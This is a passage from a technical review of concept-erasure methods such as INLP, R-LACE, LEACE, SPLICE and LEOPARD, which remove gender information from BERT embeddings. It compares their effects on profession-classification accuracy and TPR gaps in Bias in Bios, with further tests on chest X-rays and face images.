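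Gaps from different papers are not directly comparable. Three papers start from a linear head on pretrained BERT, yet their gaps before erasure are 0.184, 0.145 and 0.198. The INLP and R-LACE papers split the data the same way, but the R-LACE experiments first compressed the vectors to 300 dimensions with principal component analysis, and learned the projection from 100,000 of the 255,710 training biographies. The last paper in the table gives its gap in percentage points and does not specify how it averages over professions. So LEACE's gap of 0.084 and INLP's gap of 0.095 are not evidence that LEACE is better. Changes within one paper are a better guide, though still a rough one.

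Of the three papers, only the R-LACE paper compares TPR gaps for two erasure methods. On pretrained BERT, R-LACE deleted one direction and cut the gap by a quarter, lowering accuracy by 0.3 points. INLP deleted a hundred directions and cut the gap by a third, but lowered accuracy by 7.2 points. The number of directions does not explain this loss, because R-LACE with rank 100 reduced the gap almost as much as INLP and lowered accuracy by only 1.9 points. INLP evidently removed directions that the profession classifier relied on.

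INLP did better in its own paper, where it nearly halved the TPR gap. It ran for 300 rounds there, and in each round the gender classifier was trained only on people from one randomly chosen profession. This targets gender differences within a profession, which the TPR gap measures. The correlation between the gap and the share of women in each profession fell from 0.883 to 0.470.

Ravfogel and colleagues also tried INLP on simpler representations of the biographies. With averaged FastText word embeddings, the gap fell from 0.184 to 0.089 and accuracy from 78.1% to 73.0%. The gap's correlation with the share of women in each profession fell to 0.425, compared with 0.71 for De-Arteaga and colleagues' scrubbed biographies, even though INLP left names and pronouns in the text. With plain word counts, the gap fell from 0.203 to 0.124 and accuracy rose from 78.2% to 80.1%. In the word-count classifier,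 the weights of "ms.", "mr.", "his" and "her" changed most on average across professions, though some other words with large changes had no obvious link to gender.

### Fine-tuned models barely change

Fine-tuning BERT raised accuracy to about 85% and, without any erasure, lowered the gap from 0.145 to 0.123. Rank-1 R-LACE then lowered it only to 0.117, a change about half the standard deviation over five runs (0.011). Yet the erasure cut a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender from 96.9% to 54.6%, close to the 53.5% from always guessing "man".

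Adversarial training is meant to remove gender information during fine-tuning. A second classifier is trained to predict gender, while BERT is trained to make it fail. That classifier's accuracy ended below 55%, but newly trained classifiers could still predict gender from the same vectors more than 99% of the time. The TPR gap did not fall either. Ravfogel and colleagues conclude that the connection between predicting gender and the TPR gap is "not clear cut".

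Most of the improvement in the table comes from pretrained BERT, which is less accurate than fine-tuned BERT even before erasure. Someone who wants an accurate profession classifier would normally fine-tune, and the improvement is smaller with fine-tuning.

### Gender recovery, size of edit and speed

*LEACE* compared the three methods on pretrained BERT by plotting how accurately logistic regression could still predict gender against the mean squared change to the representations. Only LEACE reached chance accuracy with a small change. R-LACE came close, but INLP did not. In the R-LACE experiments, a linear classifier still predicted gender with 99.0% accuracy after one round of INLP, and it took about 100 rounds to bring accuracy down to chance.

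LEACE is much faster than R-LACE because it needs only means and covariances, which a program can compute in one pass through the data without storing all the vectors. In 2026, Saillenfest still described LEACE as the state of the art for linear erasure.

Some methods also hide gender from nonlinear classifiers, but Saillenfest notes that they often reduce performance on the main task. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) reports recent results on Bias in Bios. After erasure, three kinds of nonlinear classifier predicted gender at most 3.1 points better than always guessing "man", and the same kinds predicted profession with 73% to 75% accuracy.

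### Frozen and refitted heads

LEACE's most impressive result, a drop in the gap from 0.198 to 0.084, probably depends on a frozen head, though the paper is ambiguous. It first describes fitting a profession classifier on the erased embeddings, which suggests a refitted head. But it then gives separate figures for "re-fitting" the classifier on those same embeddings (78.1% accuracy and a gap of 0.158). The two sets of figures make sense together if the first head was trained on the original embeddings.

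The refitted LEACE figure is the one to compare with INLP and R-LACE, since both of those papers also retrain the head after erasure. With refitting, LEACE lowers the gap by 20%, about as much as rank-1 R-LACE. Refitting raised accuracy by 0.8 points but undid almost two thirds of the reduction in the gap. Unlike a frozen head, a refitted head can make up for the lost gender information by putting more weight on other features that help predict the profession, including features that still differ between men and women.

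Only one result, on pretrained BERT, suggests that erasure with a frozen head makes the classifier much fairer. On fine-tuned BERT, *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* found that LEACE lowered the gap by 15% with a frozen head and 8% with a refitted one. Fine-tuning and refitting each seem to reduce the benefit of erasure, and little of it remains when both are done.

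### Why refitted heads give the same answer

The similar results for R-LACE and LEACE follow from a theorem by Floris Holstege, Shauli Ravfogel and Bram Wouters in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*. If two projections delete the same directions but put the points in different subspaces, linear heads trained after each projection make identical predictions for every input, provided that training uses no regularisation (a penalty on large weights) and the loss has a unique minimum.

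The proof shows that each set of projected vectors can be converted into the other. Let $P_A$ and $P_B$ be the projections. If $P_Ax=P_Ay$, then $x-y$ lies in the shared kernel, so $P_Bx=P_By$. The map $F$ that takes $P_Ax$ to $P_Bx$ is therefore well defined, and it is linear and invertible. If the first head has weights $\theta$, a second head with weights $(F^{-1})^{\top}\theta$ gives every input the same score. The two heads can therefore produce the same set of scoring functions, so training leads to the same predictions.

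In the earlier two-dimensional example, R-LACE turns $(x_1,x_2)$ into $(0,x_2)$, and LEACE turns it into $(x_2/2,\,x_2)$. After LEACE, a head with weights $(a,b)$ gives the score $(a/2+b)\,x_2$. After R-LACE, a head can produce the same score by putting a weight of $a/2+b$ on the second number.

The results differ when the head is frozen. Suppose its weights are $(1,1)$, so its original score is $x_1+x_2$. After R-LACE the score is $x_2$, while after LEACE it is $1.5\,x_2$, the best linear estimate of the original score from $x_2$.

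Regularisation also breaks the equivalence. To produce a score of $c\,x_2$, a head needs squared weights that add up to $c^2$ after R-LACE but only $0.8\,c^2$ after LEACE. A penalty on squared weights therefore penalises the same score more after R-LACE than after LEACE.

The theorem does not apply when INLP deletes more directions than the other methods. Refitting the head cannot recover the information in those extra directions, so INLP's accuracy losses persist.

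Holstege and colleagues' own method, SPLICE, uses the freedom to choose the subspace. Later work, such as *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026), calls it SPLINCE. SPLICE keeps LEACE's condition for guardedness and adds $P\,\Sigma_{XY}=\Sigma_{XY}$, which preserves the covariances $\Sigma_{XY}$ between the embedding and the task label. It then makes the smallest edit that meets both conditions. If the task covariance in the example were $(1,1)$, SPLICE would map $(x_1,x_2)$ to $(x_2,x_2)$, with a mean squared edit of 2, compared with 1.5 for LEACE.

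Results on the full Bias in Bios dataset fit the theorem well. Holstege and colleagues compared LEACE and SPLICE with Spectral Attribute Removal (SAL), which for a binary concept is the same as Mean Projection and so can stand in for a fully successful R-LACE. With a frozen head, LEACE's smaller edit helped. Accuracy fell from 81.31% to 78.35% after SAL, but only to 81.07% after LEACE and 81.11% after SPLICE. With refitted heads, accuracy was between 81.5% and 81.6% for all three, and the gaps of 12.90, 13.13 and 13.27 points were statistically indistinguishable. The refitted heads used regularisation, so the theorem did not strictly guarantee this result.

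### When gender and profession are closely linked

Erasure should harm profession classification more when gender is a better clue to profession, because the direction that separates men from women then also helps separate the professions. Holstege and colleagues tested this by training classifiers to distinguish professors from everyone else and varying how strongly being a professor was linked to gender in the training data. Half of the people in each training set were professors. At the weakest setting, gender gave no information about who was a professor. At the strongest, 90% of men and 10% of women were professors. The test set had no such link, so a classifier could not gain by guessing from gender.

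In one experiment, BERT was fine-tuned, gender was erased from its representations, and the classifier head was refitted with regularisation. As the link between gender and profession grew stronger, SPLICE increasingly outperformed LEACE and SAL in overall accuracy and in accuracy for the worst-off combination of gender and profession. SPLICE is designed to preserve all of the covariance between BERT's representations and the profession. At the strongest setting, LEACE kept only 7% of that covariance's squared length, and SAL kept 0.1%.

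Compared with LEACE, SPLICE leaves the embeddings' information about profession in a form that a regularised head can use more easily. When Holstege and colleagues weakened the regularisation, the differences in accuracy disappeared. SPLICE and LEACE delete exactly the same direction, so by the theorem, the differences can't be explained by LEACE destroying most of the information about profession.

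INLP can greatly reduce accuracy when the task is correlated with the concept being erased. Ravfogel and colleagues ran a similar experiment on tweets, with positive or negative sentiment as the task and the writer's race, inferred from dialect, as the concept to erase. When sentiment and race were unrelated, INLP lowered accuracy from 76% to 75% and the TPR gap from 0.19 to 0.16. When 80% of the positive tweets came from one group and 80% of the negative ones from the other, INLP lowered the gap from 0.45 to 0.15, but accuracy fell from 84% to 67%. Some of that accuracy probably came from using race to predict sentiment, since the original classifier did better when the two were correlated. But 67% is also well below the 75% accuracy after INLP on the balanced data, which suggests that INLP removed information about sentiment along with race.

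## Why does gender bias remain after gender has been linearly erased?

A profession classifier can still be biased after a linear eraser has worked perfectly. The eraser makes the average embeddings of men and women equal across the whole dataset, but not necessarily within each profession. Nonlinear classifiers may still recover gender from the embeddings, and erasure does not guarantee that a profession classifier trained on them will be fair.

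### Gender differences within a profession

Linear guardedness requires the average representation of all men to equal that of all women. The averages for male and female nurses can still differ, and the TPR gap for nurses compares those two groups. He et al. use the term "conditional leakage" for gender information that can still be read among people who share a profession.

Ravfogel and colleagues accounted for this in the INLP experiments by training each gender classifier within a single profession. They ran 300 rounds over 28 professions, an average of about eleven classifiers per profession. R-LACE and LEACE compare all men with all women, regardless of profession.

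An eraser generally can't satisfy both standards. The proof by He and colleagues is short. Divide people into nurses and everyone else, and take any linear score computed from the erased embeddings. Suppose there is no leakage within either class, so that women and men have the same mean score: $m_1$ among nurses and $m_0$ among the rest. The task signal is $d=m_1-m_0$. If a share $p_F$ of women and $p_M$ of men are nurses, then

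$$\mathbb{E}[s\mid\text{woman}]-\mathbb{E}[s\mid\text{man}]=(m_0+p_F\,d)-(m_0+p_M\,d)=(p_F-p_M)\,d.$$

Global guardedness requires this difference to be zero. Both kinds of guardedness can therefore hold only if women and men are equally likely to be nurses, or if every linear score has the same average for nurses as for others.

Suppose 30% of women and 3% of men are nurses, and scores average 1 for nurses and 0 for everyone else, with no gender difference inside either class. Women would then score 0.27 higher on average because more of them are nurses. Global erasure has to remove that difference. If it lowers women's scores by 0.27 relative to men's in both classes, female nurses average 0.73 and male nurses 1, while other women average −0.27 and other men 0. Erasure could instead leave the other women at 0, but female nurses would then average only 0.1.

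The conflict is weaker for small professions. Rappers make up about 0.35% of Bias in Bios, so the shares of women and men who are rappers differ by less than one percentage point. But gender can leak within professions even when gender and profession are unrelated. LEACE deletes only one direction for a binary concept, so if gender shows up along one direction among nurses and another among professors, at least one of them remains.

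Task-Conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE), an alternative from He and colleagues, removes the gender difference within each class instead of the overall one. For a yes-or-no task, it applies the LEACE formula to two labels, one per class. Each label is a person's gender minus the class average, or zero for people outside the class. The resulting map deletes at most two directions. For 28 professions, the same construction would delete at most 28. Gender and profession labels are needed to fit the map but not to apply it.

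By design, TC-LEACE does not provide global guardedness, so an embedding that identifies someone as a nurse is still evidence that the person is a woman. That may be acceptable if the goal is to treat male and female nurses alike, but it would not satisfy Gonen and Goldberg's demand that stereotyped words stop grouping together.

### Tests on X-rays and faces

He and colleagues tested TC-LEACE on images rather than biographies. One experiment used 19,237 chest X-rays from a New Zealand hospital. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the attribute to hide was whether the patient had a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. A collapsed lung appears in 88% of images with a tube and 11% of those without.

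The scores below are AUROCs. For the tube, the AUROC is the chance that an attacker ranks a random image with a tube above a random image without one, so 0.5 means guessing. The "better attacker" is either a linear classifier or a neural network, whichever did better on validation data.

| | Original | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier detects collapsed lung | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
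| Linear attacker detects tube, same diagnosis | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Better attacker detects tube, same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Better attacker detects tube, all images | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |

TC-LEACE avoided about three quarters of LEACE's loss in diagnostic performance, and the better attacker could recover the erased concept almost equally well after either method. LEACE also produced the kind of shift that the nurse example predicts. Collapsed lungs treated with a tube had been easier to detect than untreated ones, but became harder to detect after erasure.

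Some of the linear leakage in the table comes from applying an eraser to new data. To isolate the rest, He and colleagues fitted the erasers on the same embeddings they attacked. A linear attacker who knew the diagnosis scored 0.564 and 0.530 in the two diagnosis groups after LEACE, but 0.502 and 0.483 after TC-LEACE. So gender does leak when the diagnosis is known, but the linear part of that leakage is small.

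The other experiment used photographs of faces, four vision models and 85 pairs of attributes, such as smiling and high cheekbones. After LEACE, the better attacker scored between 0.860 and 0.900 among images with the same task label. Most of this leakage was nonlinear. With CLIP, a linear attacker given the task label scored only 0.579 on average, and 0.619 on the most strongly linked third of pairs. TC-LEACE's accuracy advantage was also limited to strongly linked pairs, and across all pairs it was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

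SPLICE, which He and colleagues call SPLINCE, does not escape the conflict, because it keeps the task signal while enforcing global guardedness.

### Nonlinear classifiers still find gender

For biographies, the larger problem is that nonlinear classifiers can still recover gender after linear erasure. Saillenfest and Lemberger trained a neural network to predict gender from pretrained BERT embeddings. Its accuracy was 99.4% before erasure and 98.6% after LEACE.

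This is consistent with the claims made for the three methods, which cover protection only against linear predictors. *LEACE* conjectures that general nonlinear erasure is intractable, and *Shielded Representations* (Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov, 2023) notes that Ravfogel and colleagues considered it an open problem.

Even linear classifiers can leak gender when one feeds into another. *Log-Linear Guardedness and Its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2023) showed that a classifier with two output classes cannot leak the erased concept under certain assumptions, but that one with more classes sometimes can. For example, suppose half of the men are at −1 on a line, the other half at +1, and all women at 0. The means are equal, so gender is guarded. A linear classifier with three classes and scores $-2x$, $1$ and $2x$ assigns these three points to three different classes. A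 second linear classifier, given only the predicted class, can then identify every woman. A profession classifier with 28 classes could leak gender in the same way.

Several newer methods try to block nonlinear classifiers too:

- LEOPARD searches for an orthogonal projection that makes the whole distribution of male embeddings match the female one. It minimises the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance that, with the kernel used here, is zero only when two distributions are identical.
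- Obliviator repeatedly trains a small neural network to transform the embeddings. The network reduces the covariance between gender and smooth nonlinear functions of the embedding, while it tries to keep other information.
- MUtE first predicts the gender of each embedding, then applies a separate invertible map for each gender. Both maps push the embeddings towards the same normal distribution.

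The table gives results on Bias in Bios with pretrained BERT. FaRM and KRaM are earlier nonlinear methods. Always guessing "man" would give a gender accuracy of 53.5%.

| Source | Method | Gender accuracy, % | Profession accuracy, % | TPR gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saillenfest and Lemberger | none | 99.4 | 80.0 | 0.156 |
| same | LEACE | 98.6 | 79.8 | not reported |
| same | FaRM | 58.8 | 55.6 | 0.073 |
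| same | KRaM | 56.4 | 51.4 | 0.065 |
| same | LEOPARD after LEACE, keeps 350 dimensions | 67.4 | 72.7 | 0.104 |
| same | LEOPARD after LEACE, keeps 250 | 59.7 | 70.1 | 0.106 |
| same | LEOPARD after LEACE, keeps 50 | 54.1 | 54.1 | 0.082 |
| same | LEOPARD alone, keeps 10 | 58.8 | 53.4 | 0.066 |
| Saillenfest | MUtE | 53.2 | 70.2 | 0.091 |

Preventing a neural network from recovering gender lowered profession accuracy by about ten points with the best methods here, and by more than twenty with the others. LEACE lowers accuracy very little by comparison, but such a network can still recover almost all the gender information.

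*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* compares its method, Obliviator, with INLP but not with R-LACE or LEACE. Obliviator brought gender accuracy down to chance, while the best of the other methods left it 8 points above chance on pretrained BERT and 14 points above on fine-tuned BERT. Obliviator also reduced profession accuracy, by an amount that depended on the language model. The loss was small with embeddings from a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model when profession labels were available during erasure.

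### When a failed attack is not proof of erasure

A classifier may fail to predict gender simply because it is too weak. While developing Obliviator, the researchers trained one encoder and tested whether classifiers could predict gender from its output. Neural networks did no better than chance, but a support vector machine was right about 80% of the time. When the researchers reduced the number of dimensions, the neural networks reached similar accuracy, which showed that the encoder had not removed the gender information.

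MUtE's results seem to contain a leak of this kind. For each profession, Saillenfest compared the share of women and the share of men whom a classifier assigned to it. The differences, without their signs, added up to 0.391 over all professions, down from 0.572 before erasure. If the embeddings contained no gender information, the sum would be close to zero. With 53.5% men, someone who guessed gender from the predicted profession alone could be right at least

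$$\tfrac12\left(1+\tfrac12\cdot 0.391-0.07\right)\approx 56\%$$

of the time. That is about three points better than the neural network that tried to predict gender directly. Obliviator's corresponding sum is about 0.41 on BERT, so it probably leaves a similar leak.

### Gender prediction is a poor guide to fairness

Researchers often judge debiasing by measuring bias in the embeddings, because that is easier than testing every possible use. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2021) compared WEAT scores, one such measure, with the bias of hundreds of models in two applications: working out which words refer to the same person and detecting hate speech. They found no correlation that held across tasks and languages.

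In *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) debiased models while fine-tuning them on two tasks, one of which was predicting professions from biographies. They then measured how easily a probe could extract gender from the models. This measure was a better indicator of debiasing than a version of WEAT, and it could reveal superficial debiasing. Gender prediction is therefore still useful as a warning sign, although a low score does not establish fairness.

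The R-LACE experiments on fine-tuned BERT had already led Ravfogel and colleagues to doubt the connection between gender prediction and the TPR gap. Results from LEOPARD, a nonlinear erasure method, support that doubt. When LEOPARD kept 250 dimensions instead of 350, gender accuracy fell from 67.4% to 59.7%, but the TPR gap stayed about the same. When it kept only ten, gender was about as easy to predict as with 250, but the gap was much smaller.

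A likely reason is that the ten-dimension version also made professions hard to predict. A classifier that labels everyone a professor has a TPR gap of zero but is useless. In the table above, every gap below 0.09 comes with a profession accuracy below 56%. Obliviator reduces the gap on BERT from 0.157 to 0.046, but this is hard to judge without an exact profession accuracy.

The RMS gap can also understate improvement. With 250 dimensions, LEOPARD lowered it by only about a third, but the correlation between a profession's gap and its share of women fell from 0.84 to 0.13. The remaining errors followed stereotypes much less closely, and some are probably sampling noise.

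Even perfect erasure would not guarantee equal treatment. If embeddings contained no gender information, a classifier would label the same share of women and men as nurses. Take the earlier example, in which 30% of women and 3% of men are nurses, and suppose the classifier correctly labels 90% of nurses of either gender. Even with no false positives among women, it labels 27% of women as nurses. To label 27% of men as nurses, it would have to mislabel about a quarter of the men who are not nurses. A useful classifier must therefore have a different true positive rate or false positive rate for women and men, which is the nonlinear form of He and colleagues' conflict.

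Measuring gender prediction across everyone can also lead to choosing the wrong eraser. In the X-ray experiment, TC-LEACE appears to leak more than LEACE when the attacker is tested on all images together, but not when it is tested on images with the same diagnosis. He and colleagues also tested a method that subtracts the part of each embedding predicted from the sensitive attribute. A neural attacker given the diagnosis then detected the tube better than it did from the original embeddings, by 0.066 to 0.142.

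The developers of these methods do not claim that they remove all gender bias. Ravfogel and colleagues expect other forms of it to remain, and they urge practitioners to treat adversarial erasure as preliminary research and test it on the data and fairness measures they will use. Saillenfest and Lemberger warn that LEOPARD addresses one technical definition of bias and may not work under others. Saillenfest adds that erasing one attribute could make a model rely more on unprotected features that stand in for it, and so worsen bias for some groups.
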